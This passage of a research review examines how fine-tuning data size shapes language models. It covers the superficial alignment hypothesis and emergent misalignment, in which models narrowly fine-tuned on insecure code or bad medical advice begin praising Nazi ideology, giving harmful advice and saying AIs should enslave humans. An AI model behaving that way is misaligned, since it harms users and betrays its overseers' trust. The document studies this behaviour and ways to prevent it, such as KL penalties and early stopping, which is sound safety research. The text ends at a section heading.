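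A model can learn new features without losing old ones. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports simulations in which a small pretrained network learned a new feature with little distortion of its old ones. This worked both with training at two different speeds and with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights.

The evidence on the amount of fine-tuning is less direct. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned all their counting models for 10,000 steps, so their results don't show whether more training would turn a wrapper into a deeper change. Izmailov and colleagues found that training length had little effect, but they used datasets where the core feature remained useful throughout. Fine-tuning is most likely to overwrite features that the model never uses on the new data, and this may have happened in the models that lost 38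 points of accuracy in Hwang and colleagues' benchmark. The drop in accuracy isn't enough to show this, because a new last layer might have recovered part of the loss.

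## Does fine-tuning on a small dataset teach anything new?

If fine-tuning often keeps a model's pretrained features and only changes how much weight they get, a small dataset could change its behaviour a great deal. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, this reweighting is most of what happens when developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) state the hypothesis in *LIMA*: "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On their view, later training only teaches the model which familiar formats to use with people, so a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

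Here, "amount" at first means the number of distinct examples. Supporters of the hypothesis also count trained parameters, and the most useful recent work measures the amount in bits.

### A thousand examples, thirteen parameters or a prompt

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses. They took 750 from online forums, how-to articles and other existing collections, and wrote most of the rest themselves in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA was competitive for its time but weaker than GPT-4, whose answers the crowdworkers preferred in the other 57% of comparisons.

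LIMA's training data contained no conversations, and in live chats it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46. So few examples can hardly have taught the model what conversation is. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA on increasingly large samples of forum answers, but ChatGPT rated its responses no higher after a 16-fold increase in data. More varied prompts and better answers in the training data did raise the ratings.

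Other researchers count how few numbers they have to train. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They left each weight matrix $W$ frozen and added a correction,

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u)\,V^{\top}.$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the main directions of $W$, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which many matrices can share. With 13 such numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning reached only 83%.

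The contrast makes sense because the only useful signal in reinforcement learning was whether each attempted answer was right. That is at most one bit per attempt, or about 11 kilobytes over the whole run. Supervised fine-tuning instead requires the model to fit every word of a worked solution, including wording that doesn't matter.

The 13 trained parameters are shared across the model, so they can alter billions of weights. The 15-point gain also calls for some caution, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned and, as Morris and colleagues mention, Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They also report other researchers' baseline of 88.2% for the model before this fine-tuning, so part of the gain may come from the test setup. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised average accuracy on six math benchmarks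 from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from fine-tuning all 7.6 billion.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, left the weights of pretrained models unchanged and instead gave the models a prompt of 1,011 tokens (words or pieces of words), consisting of general instructions and three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then rated the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

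| Pretrained model | With the prompt | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With a bare template instead of the prompt, Llama-2-7B scored 2.90.

To see what fine-tuning had changed, Lin and colleagues let a fine-tuned model write a response, then checked how highly the pretrained model ranked each token given the text before it. The token was the pretrained model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which Lin and colleagues call stylistic.

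This comparison understates the effect of fine-tuning because the pretrained model predicted each token from the text the fine-tuned model had already written. Once a response begins with "I'm sorry, but", almost any language model will predict a refusal, so nearly all the later tokens count as unchanged. But the first few words determine whether the user gets an answer, so fine-tuning that changes only 5% of the tokens can still turn an answer into a refusal.

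Lin and colleagues say tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) applies a similar analysis to models trained to reason and concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than the earlier findings implied.

### Scores that keep rising with more data

Critics of the hypothesis point to tasks with right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned pretrained Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on samples of 100 examples and upwards, always for three passes. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law,

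$$P = aD^{1/b}.$$

A larger $b$ means a flatter curve. The table gives the fitted values for Llama-3-8B. The last three columns follow from them.

| Task (training data) | Most examples | $a$ | $b$ | Fit at 100 examples | Fit at the most | Relative gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K) | 7,500 | 19.47 | 7.66 | 36% | 62% | 9% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 2,700 | 11.54 | 7.77 | 21% | 32% | 9% |
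| Coding (StarCoder) | 10,000 | 27.14 | 23.43 | 33% | 40% | 3% |
| Following instructions (Conifer) | 5,000 | 31.06 | 11.90 | 46% | 64% | 6% |
| Following instructions (Dolly) | 15,000 | 30.94 | 21.12 | 38% | 49% | 3% |

None of the curves levels off within the range tested, which makes it hard to argue that a small sample is enough. But the curves are only rough fits. The one for multi-step questions gives 28% at 1,000 examples, where the model scored 36%. The math curve would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples, so it must eventually level off.

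The strongest challenge to LIMA's evidence comes from Raghavendra and colleagues, who fine-tuned one Llama-3-8B model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA model got 14.7% right and the GSM8K model got 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's own comparison prompt, it preferred the LIMA model's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24% of the time. Evidently a judge can reward an answer's style even when the answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues relied mainly on human judges, who may be harder to fool, but their finding that quality plateaued as they added examples came from ChatGPT's ratings.

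Raghavendra and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to sort the models' mistakes. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall. This partly supports the hypothesis, since style did saturate quickly. They also report that the total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors almost perfectly ($r^2$ of 0.98 for math), but this is weaker evidence than it seems because there were only four training sizes and most wrong answers to a math problem presumably contain a reasoning error.

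Better reasoning scores could still come from abilities the model already had. Facts about events after pretraining are a cleaner test, because the model can't have learned them already. The researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. They used these events to fine-tune both the pretrained model and a version that had first been trained to answer multi-step questions. They then asked both models questions that needed one more step than the training data gave, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023.

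| | Before learning the events | After fine-tuning on them | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| After practice on multi-step questions | 27% | 55% | 71% |

So fine-tuning on 100 examples can teach something new. Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that the practice helped the model absorb new facts, but the fine-tuning results hardly support that, because the two versions gained about the same amount (25 and 28 points). The practiced model did make much better use of an event in its prompt.

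Lambert (2025) objects more broadly in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but these gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. Developers also now use far more compute in the later stages of training than LIMA's example suggests is worthwhile. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% as many as pretraining, and Lambert expects such shares to keep growing.

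Lambert partly agrees with the hypothesis, though. An earlier Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, argued that post-training (all the training after pretraining) mostly draws out and amplifies what a model can already do. One dataset kept improving models' mathematics up to 14.3 million worked examples, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems did better still, which is easier to explain if the ability was already there. By September 2026, Lambert's book applied this view only to lighter post-training, not to the compute-intensive training of frontier models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "superficial" means and how much training counts as a small amount.

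### Measuring the change in bits

Examples, parameters and prompt tokens are different units, so it is hard to compare 1,000 examples with 13 parameters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) converts all three into the length of a computer program.

A task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs, such as math problems, and a rule for scoring outputs. The task's complexity at score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$. A program that solves 90% of math problems from nothing would presumably be very long, because it would need to understand English. The conditional complexity is the same quantity for programs that can also use a model's weights $\theta$ for free:

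$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

The hypothesis is then that many tasks are complex on their own but simple given a pretrained model. No fixed threshold separates simple tasks from complex ones, so the researchers plot the score against the program length.

Each kind of adaptation becomes a Python script with something attached. The length excludes the original model's weights and standard software libraries.

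- **A dataset.** The script contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model's own predictions compress the examples, much as in Lovering and colleagues' measure of extractability, so text that the model finds predictable is nearly free.
- **An adapter.** The script contains the trained numbers and adds them to the model, at 16 bits each. A standard adapter of the smallest size on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers and takes up 16 kilobytes. Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers would take up 208 bits, plus the code for applying them.
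- **A prompt.** The script contains a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and puts in front of every question.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many versions of each on three pretrained models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. With a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes), Olmo3 32B solved 72.2%. At least 2,000 of those bits must be the script itself, so the part specific to math is under 300 bytes. With 151 kilobytes, about the size of a typical ImageNet photograph, it solved 78.4%, and much longer programs did not do substantially better. On English-to-French translation, 499 bytes raised Olmo3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On following instructions, all three models reached their best scores with programs of no more than a few megabytes.

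Prompts gave the best results for the shortest programs, datasets for medium-length ones and adapters for the longest. The three lines of support for the hypothesis are therefore compatible, because they are different ways of finding a short program.

This also makes the critics' main result much less persuasive. Scores can keep rising with more data while the total information stays small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained on 395,000 math examples that expand on GSM8K's training set, and by their estimate the whole set compresses to about 4 megabytes. The entire rise that Raghavendra and colleagues measured on GSM8K thus came from a few megabytes at most. Lambert's point about compute needn't conflict with a short program either, because the measure doesn't count the compute used to find the program.

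Reaching a pretrained model's best score can take far more than a few kilobytes, however.

| Pretrained model | Task | Best score | Length of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3 7B | Math | 67.6% | 625 kilobytes |
| Olmo3 7B | Following instructions | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes |
| SmolLM3 3B | Math | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes |

When the researchers started from post-trained versions of these two models, going beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, and SmolLM3's best math score rose to 82.8%. They conclude that post-training lets a much shorter program reach the strong performance that pretraining makes possible.

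The direction of that result is plausible, but its size is uncertain. No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so each length is only an upper limit, and failing to find a short program is weak evidence that none exists. The 6.2-gigabyte figure is almost certainly too high, because it is the size of a full copy of SmolLM3's fine-tuned weights. The researchers got those weights by training on a dataset that compresses to about 4 megabytes, and a program containing the dataset could in principle repeat the training. They make a similar argument against earlier work that compressed fine-tuned weights to one bit per parameter.

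The post-training data for both models also included training material for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, so some of the drop in program length may mean that post-training had already taught the models these particular tasks. The post-trained model's weights may already contain information that a pretrained model has to get from the program, so a short remaining program does not show that post-training added little.

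The definition also depends on how long the shortest program would be without a pretrained model, which nobody knows. The claim that these tasks are complex on their own is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable one for mathematics and translation.

### Small in information, large in behaviour

A change of a few hundred bytes raised a model's math score from under 30% to 72%. The number of bits in a change is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour it affects. In an extreme case, a program that reverses every answer from a yes-or-no classifier needs almost no information, but it lowers accuracy from 90% to 10%.

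Something similar can happen with shortcuts. If a pretrained model already represents both word overlap and entailment, and a program can refer to either, one more bit is enough to specify which to follow. That bit determines the model's answer to every HANS pair on which the two disagree.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a different way of counting bits, which makes the same point from the side of training. They measure how badly the model predicts each training label just before it learns from it, and subtract how badly the finished model predicts new ones:

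$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the code length in bits of the $i$-th label, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average code length of a new label after training. If a model can use 1,024 answer formats and assigns them equal probability, the first label takes 10 bits to encode and identifies the right format, so later labels take none. The total is only 10 bits, even though the format of every future answer has changed. If the labels are random, the total stays near zero, because the model can memorize thousands of them without getting better at predicting new ones.

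Program length measures the shortest way anyone has found to get a behaviour out of a model, while excess description length measures how much a model learns in a particular training run that helps with new examples. Donoway and colleagues want to use excess description length to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching one, which they expect to follow different patterns as the data grow. They support this with proofs and toy models, and leave the measurements on real models to a companion paper.

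Few bits don't make a change gradual or mild either. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, consider reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the pretrained model. If $p_0$ is the pretrained probability of a response, $q$ its probability after ideal training and $R$ its reward, then for any two responses $a$ and $b$

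$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}.$$

Let $a$ be a careful solution that the pretrained model gives a thousandth as often as a careless one, $b$. If $a$ earns one more point of reward than $b$ and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the probability of $a$ relative to $b$ by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which makes $a$ 22 times as likely as $b$. The model appears to have learned a new skill, but sampling a few thousand answers before training would have shown that it already had that skill.

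Li and Liu call this elicitation, and use "creation" only for training that lets a model produce what it could not practically have produced before. Whether a behaviour counts as new therefore depends on how hard someone was willing to look for it. The boundary is vague, as they acknowledge, but this test is more useful than asking whether the pretrained model gave the behaviour a probability of exactly zero, which language models almost never do. By this standard, 1,000 examples can create as well as elicit, since the 100 news events were new to the model, although LIMA's conversational ability was probably elicited.

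None of this evidence shows that a change which adds little information affects only style, though people often infer this from the superficial alignment hypothesis. The 13-parameter update changed how many math problems a model got right. Refusing to help someone do harm is also more than a matter of tone, and 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples showed the assistant partly or fully rejecting a harmful request. After training, LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues did not test a version without those 13 examples, so it is unknown how much they contributed.

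A change that a short program can produce may still be hard to undo. If a short program turns a pretrained model into a well-behaved assistant, then $C(\text{good behaviour} \mid \theta_{\text{pretrained}})$ is small. How easily someone could undo the training depends on a separate quantity, $C(\text{bad behaviour} \mid \theta_{\text{assistant}})$, which could still be large or small. Jain and colleagues' wrappers are a reason to suspect that it is often small, since the old abilities in their models could still be recovered, but only experiments that try to undo the training can measure it.

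## How does the amount of narrow fine-tuning affect broad misbehaviour?

Fine-tuning a model to do one bad thing can make it misbehave in many other ways. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered only with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. In reply to ordinary questions, it also began to praise Nazi ideology, give harmful advice and say that AIs should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

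The 20% figure probably overestimates how often the model misbehaves. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers picked the eight questions after seeing the answers, because those answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still a large change for a model fine-tuned only on code.

"Amount" here means the number of distinct examples unless stated otherwise, though the dispute over when to stop training is about update steps.

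### Two rules that fit the same answers

The 6,000 examples are ambiguous in the same way as the datasets in earlier sections, because a narrow rule and a broad rule both predict every training answer. A model could learn to write insecure code when someone asks for code, or it could learn to be malicious in general.

Three control experiments suggest that the broad rule causes the misbehaviour. In the first, Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code. In the second, they used the same insecure code, but the user openly asked for it, for example for teaching. In the third, they trained models to comply with harmful requests. None of these models became misaligned in a similar way. The second control is the most informative because the models were trained on the same answers as before, so insecure code alone can't be responsible. Supplying a flaw that the user has asked for isn't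 malicious, so the broad rule no longer explains the data.

If the developer wants insecure code and nothing else, the narrow rule is the core feature and the broad rule is a shortcut. None of the 6,000 examples contradicts the broad rule by giving a helpful answer to a question about something other than code.

### More examples and more passes

In a conference talk on the *Emergent Misalignment* experiments, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported that broad misbehaviour grows with the size of the dataset but that training for several epochs did not increase it. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, the researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. The log-probability of the misaligned option similarly leveled off after the first pass through the training data.

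A larger dataset also means more update steps, so the extra steps could have caused the first result. The second result makes this less likely, because extra passes over the data also add steps. Utama and colleagues' results on MNLI support the same conclusion. In both cases, though, extra passes may hardly change the weights of a model that already fits its data.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update on the Alignment Forum, describes training adapters of different ranks on very small sets of bad medical advice. An adapter's rank limits how complicated its correction to the model's weights can be. After many passes over about 4 examples, a rank-1 adapter gave bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned, but adding a fifth example sometimes made it broadly misaligned. For a rank-32 adapter, the number of examples that gave the same narrow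 result was between 15 and 25.

Memorization may explain this. An adapter can store a few answers individually, but a general rule is an easier way to fit a larger set. The higher number for the larger adapter is consistent with this explanation. But these models hadn't learned the narrow rule very well. They gave bad medical advice much less often than models trained on the full dataset, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

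*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that compares emergent misalignment across 8 open-weight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. The researchers required at least 4,000 examples per dataset so that a weak result was less likely to come from having too little data. They did not vary the number of examples, so 4,000 isn't a measured threshold.

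The number of examples also doesn't determine how much fine-tuning changes a model. Qwen3.8-27B was trained on the same datasets as the other models in this benchmark but showed almost no broad misalignment. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual architecture may be the reason. Their adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 layers use a different component to move information between tokens, and the adapters left that component unchanged.

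### Why the broad rule wins

If the broad rule is a shortcut, counterexamples should help. The forum update describes training a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, then adding good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. The misalignment disappeared only when the bad advice was down to a twelfth of the data, and by then the model had hardly learned the medical task.

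They succeeded with a direct constraint on behaviour. The model minimized

$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual loss on bad medical advice. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities on other subjects differ from those of the original chat model. Unlike the weight penalty that Utama and colleagues used, this one lets the weights move freely as long as behaviour outside medicine stays the same.

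| Training | Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

The model can therefore learn the narrow rule, but it doesn't do so under ordinary training. It isn't obvious why the penalty worked when the counterexamples failed. The penalty's strength may be part of the reason, since the best narrow model of one type used a $\beta$ of a million. The penalty also compares whole probability distributions, which contain more information than a single good answer.

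The proportion of harmful data needed to cause broad misbehaviour varies. Betley and colleagues cite work by OpenAI researchers in which at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure code. The forum update cites a figure of 25% from the same work for advice within a single domain. Good answers from the same domain contradict the narrow rule just as much as the broad one.

The formal paper on this work, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the general solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. The forum update explains the tests. For efficiency, the researchers scaled each trained adapter up and down and measured its loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss and usually needed a smaller change to the weights. For stability, they replaced the trained weights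 $x$ with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y,$$

where $y$ is random noise orthogonal to $x$ and $\varepsilon$ controls how much of it they add. The narrow solution's performance deteriorated faster.

They also trained a model to the narrow solution, then removed the penalty and continued training on the same data. The model drifted back to the general solution and became broadly misaligned. This is strong evidence that the data favors the general solution, because the narrow model already did the task well. The drift is reversible, since a broadly misaligned model eventually learned the narrow solution when they added the penalty.

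Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers at first, but gave some once the researchers scaled up the adapter's weights. These models had already learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show in their answers.

Something similar can happen with longer training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalizes selected internal features to prevent emergent misalignment. It works for one epoch, but misalignment eventually returns if training continues. Extra epochs can therefore matter when a constraint suppresses the broad rule, even though they seem to add little in ordinary training. Presumably an unconstrained model has learned the broad rule by the end of the first epoch, while a constrained one needs more training to get around the constraint.

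It is surprising that a malicious model should be better at giving bad medical advice than a model trained to do only that. One of the researchers suggested a reason in the discussion below the forum update. The narrow rule needs a check for whether a question is medical, and an occasional failure of that check is expensive. Suppose a narrow model gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of medical questions but 0.001 on the rest. Its average loss is

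$$-0.95\ln 0.9 - 0.05\ln 0.001 \approx 0.45.$$

A malicious model that gives every training answer a probability of 0.7 has a loss of only 0.36, though its average probability is lower. A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions, so the check for them should rarely fail. The researcher had not yet tested the idea, and it remains a conjecture.

Another possibility is that pretraining makes malice easy to bring out. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution influences the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow solution does. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model, which hadn't been trained as an assistant, so emergent misalignment doesn't require safety training.

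The two-feature regression shows how an easy feature could dominate at every dataset size. Suppose both rules fit all $n$ examples and both weights start at zero. Let $a_b$ and $a_n$ be the sizes of the signals for the broad and narrow rules. Their contributions to the output after training are

$$\frac{n a_b^2}{\lambda + n(a_b^2 + a_n^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n a_n^2}{\lambda + n(a_b^2 + a_n^2)}.$$

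More data raises the contributions of both the broad and narrow rules until they level off, but the ratio between them never changes. If the broad signal is twice as large, the broad rule contributes 80% of the total. This agrees with the finding that misalignment increases with dataset size, and it suggests that more examples of the same kind won't make a model narrower. But the regression treats new examples and repeated passes alike, so it can't explain why only new examples increased misalignment.

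### Can training stop in time?

If a model learns the task before it becomes misaligned, a developer could stop fine-tuning in between. Betley and colleagues looked for such a gap in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from Alibaba. They fine-tuned one version on secure code and another on insecure code, and tested both every 10 steps. Before step 40, the two versions began to differ in how well they wrote insecure code. Their log-probabilities for misaligned answers diverged at around step 40. After that, the insecure version kept getting better at writing insecure code and more misaligned.

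The paper's wording leaves its conclusion unclear. The introduction calls the skill and the misalignment "closely intertwined", while the results section says they are "not tightly coupled" in a way that would let early stopping work. Either way, the researchers doubt that early stopping is a simple remedy. Their curves support this doubt only moderately, because the skill appears before the misalignment and they do not report how much of the skill the model had learned by step 40.

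Schreiber and Goldstein reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 coding examples and found consistent misalignment in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Three others became misaligned in one of two runs. For each of the seven affected runs, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the model was no more misaligned than a version trained on secure code. By that checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the task on average. The table also lists how many examples each model had seen by then, calculated from the 128 examples in each step.

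| Run | Last safe step | Examples seen | Share of task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% |

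The right time to stop training differs between models and between runs of the same model. Stopping both Qwen3-235B runs at step 24 would have left the second one misaligned. Progress on the task alone doesn't indicate when to stop, so a developer would have to keep testing for misalignment during training.

The two studies also measured different things.

| | Betley and colleagues | Schreiber and Goldstein |
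|---|---|---|
| Models | One, with 32 billion parameters | 12, with 4 to 671 billion |
| Training examples | 6,000 | 5,400 |
| Update steps | More than 300 | 43 |
| Runs per dataset | 5 | 2 for nearly every model |
| Test | Eight questions, and log-probabilities of misaligned answers | 240 unfinished sentences |
| Sign of misalignment | Insecure and secure curves separate | Statistically significant gap in average score |

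Step numbers aren't comparable between the two studies. If Betley and colleagues' 300-odd steps covered the data once, each step used fewer than 20 examples, so the model had been trained on fewer than 800 by step 40. DeepSeek-V3.1 had been trained on 1,024 by step 8. Measured in examples, the 32-billion-parameter model began to change at least as early as the models in the second study.

Log-probabilities can also show a change before it is common enough to appear in sampled answers. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same amount to the log-odds of a bad answer on every kind of question. If the log-odds start at −2 for insecure code and −8 for unrelated questions, the initial rates of bad answers are 12% and 0.03%. Adding 4 to the log-odds raises these rates to 88% and 1.8%, so the model seems to have learned the task without becoming misaligned. Adding another 2 raises them to 98% and 12%, so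 a steady change in log-odds would look like two separate stages in the sampled answers.

This is more of a concern because Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if its difference from the secure version was not statistically significant, and a small difference can easily go undetected. In one Llama-3.1-70B run, a gap of 0.99 points on a 10-point scale just missed significance ($p = 0.051$), while a gap of 1.02 in Qwen3-235B was highly significant. They also searched backwards from the end of training for the latest checkpoint that passed, so a checkpoint that passed by chance could make the safe period look longer than it was.

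Comparing each model with a version trained on secure code is still a good choice, because other fine-tuning can weaken alignment too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that even training on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether early stopping only hides misalignment. They gave the models system prompts, such as one telling them to be evil, and counted the misaligned answers. With the evil prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 45% misaligned answers if stopped early, 36% if trained on secure code and 74% after full training on insecure code, so stopping early seems to have prevented most of the change. In Qwen3-235B, however, misalignment had formed before it became visible. With several hostile prompts, the early-stopped version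 gave between 43% and 48% misaligned answers, close to the 52% to 53% of the fully trained version and well above the 21% to 27% of the version trained on secure code.

Early stopping also failed when the training data was closer to the test. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned on the same benchmark. One had no safe checkpoint, and the other 11 had their last safe checkpoint between steps 1 and 4, after at most 512 examples. By then, their training loss had fallen by an average of only 39% of its eventual drop. Some of this misalignment may not be emergent misalignment, because the benchmark includes questions about human safety, which overlap with medical advice.

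Zhang and colleagues' results fit the medical case better than the coding one. In most of their experiments on models from two families, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell. To try to avoid this, they tested 29 learning schedules, which change the size of the updates over time, on a dataset of risky financial advice. None produced a substantially better aligned model at the same or a lower loss. On their largest set of questions, the biggest such advantage was about 2 points out of 100.

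These findings can be compatible with models learning the task before they become misaligned. A model that already writes insecure code nearly every time can still lower its loss by becoming more confident or by matching the style of the training answers. Misalignment could keep rising as the loss falls further, even after the measured skill has leveled off. The conflict over early stopping is therefore smaller than it first appears. Models trained on insecure code often go through a period when they do the task without obvious misbehaviour, but there is little evidence of such a period for models trained on harmful advice.

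Reducing the size of the weight change may be an alternative to using an intermediate checkpoint. OpenAI doesn't give its fine-tuning customers these checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so it is unclear how well this would work for other models.

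It is also uncertain which models are most at risk. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and misalignment, with consistent effects only above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size, and their most affected model had 14 billion parameters. But their largest model had only 70 billion, so they couldn't test the range above 200 billion, and the 14-billion-parameter model also lost some general ability, which may have inflated its score. Both studies found that insecure code has a weak effect on most open models. In the benchmark, models trained on it had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, although they showed a moderate increase in discrimination on another test.

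### Which questions the misalignment reaches

A broadly misaligned model can still misbehave more on some questions than on others. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when asked to write them as Python strings. They also fine-tuned models on number sequences that another model had produced when told to be evil. Those models were most misaligned when a question resembled the training data, starting with a list of numbers and ending with a request for a short list.

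The model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions will get misaligned answers afterwards. Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations that each test question produced before fine-tuning and used simple regressions to predict how aligned the answers would be after it. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions. The rest depends on the fine-tuning data or remains unexplained.

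*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct measure. It averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts and calculated how far each test prompt lay from that average. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship because it comes from the best layer of each model and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, but the correlation also appeared in many other layers.

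The format of the data had a large effect even when the content stayed the same. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets so that the same bad advice appeared either as conversation or as code. On average, misalignment was 52.5% lower with the code versions. Most test questions are conversational, so the code examples presumably resembled them less. A model could not learn from thousands more examples in the same format whether the behaviour should depend on that format.

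Evidence is mixed on whether models learn a single general solution. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converged on the same internal direction for misalignment, but Li and colleagues found this only for datasets with similar formats. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. These models may therefore not all have learned the same feature, even though "be malicious" is a useful label for what they do.

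### A shortcut in the cure

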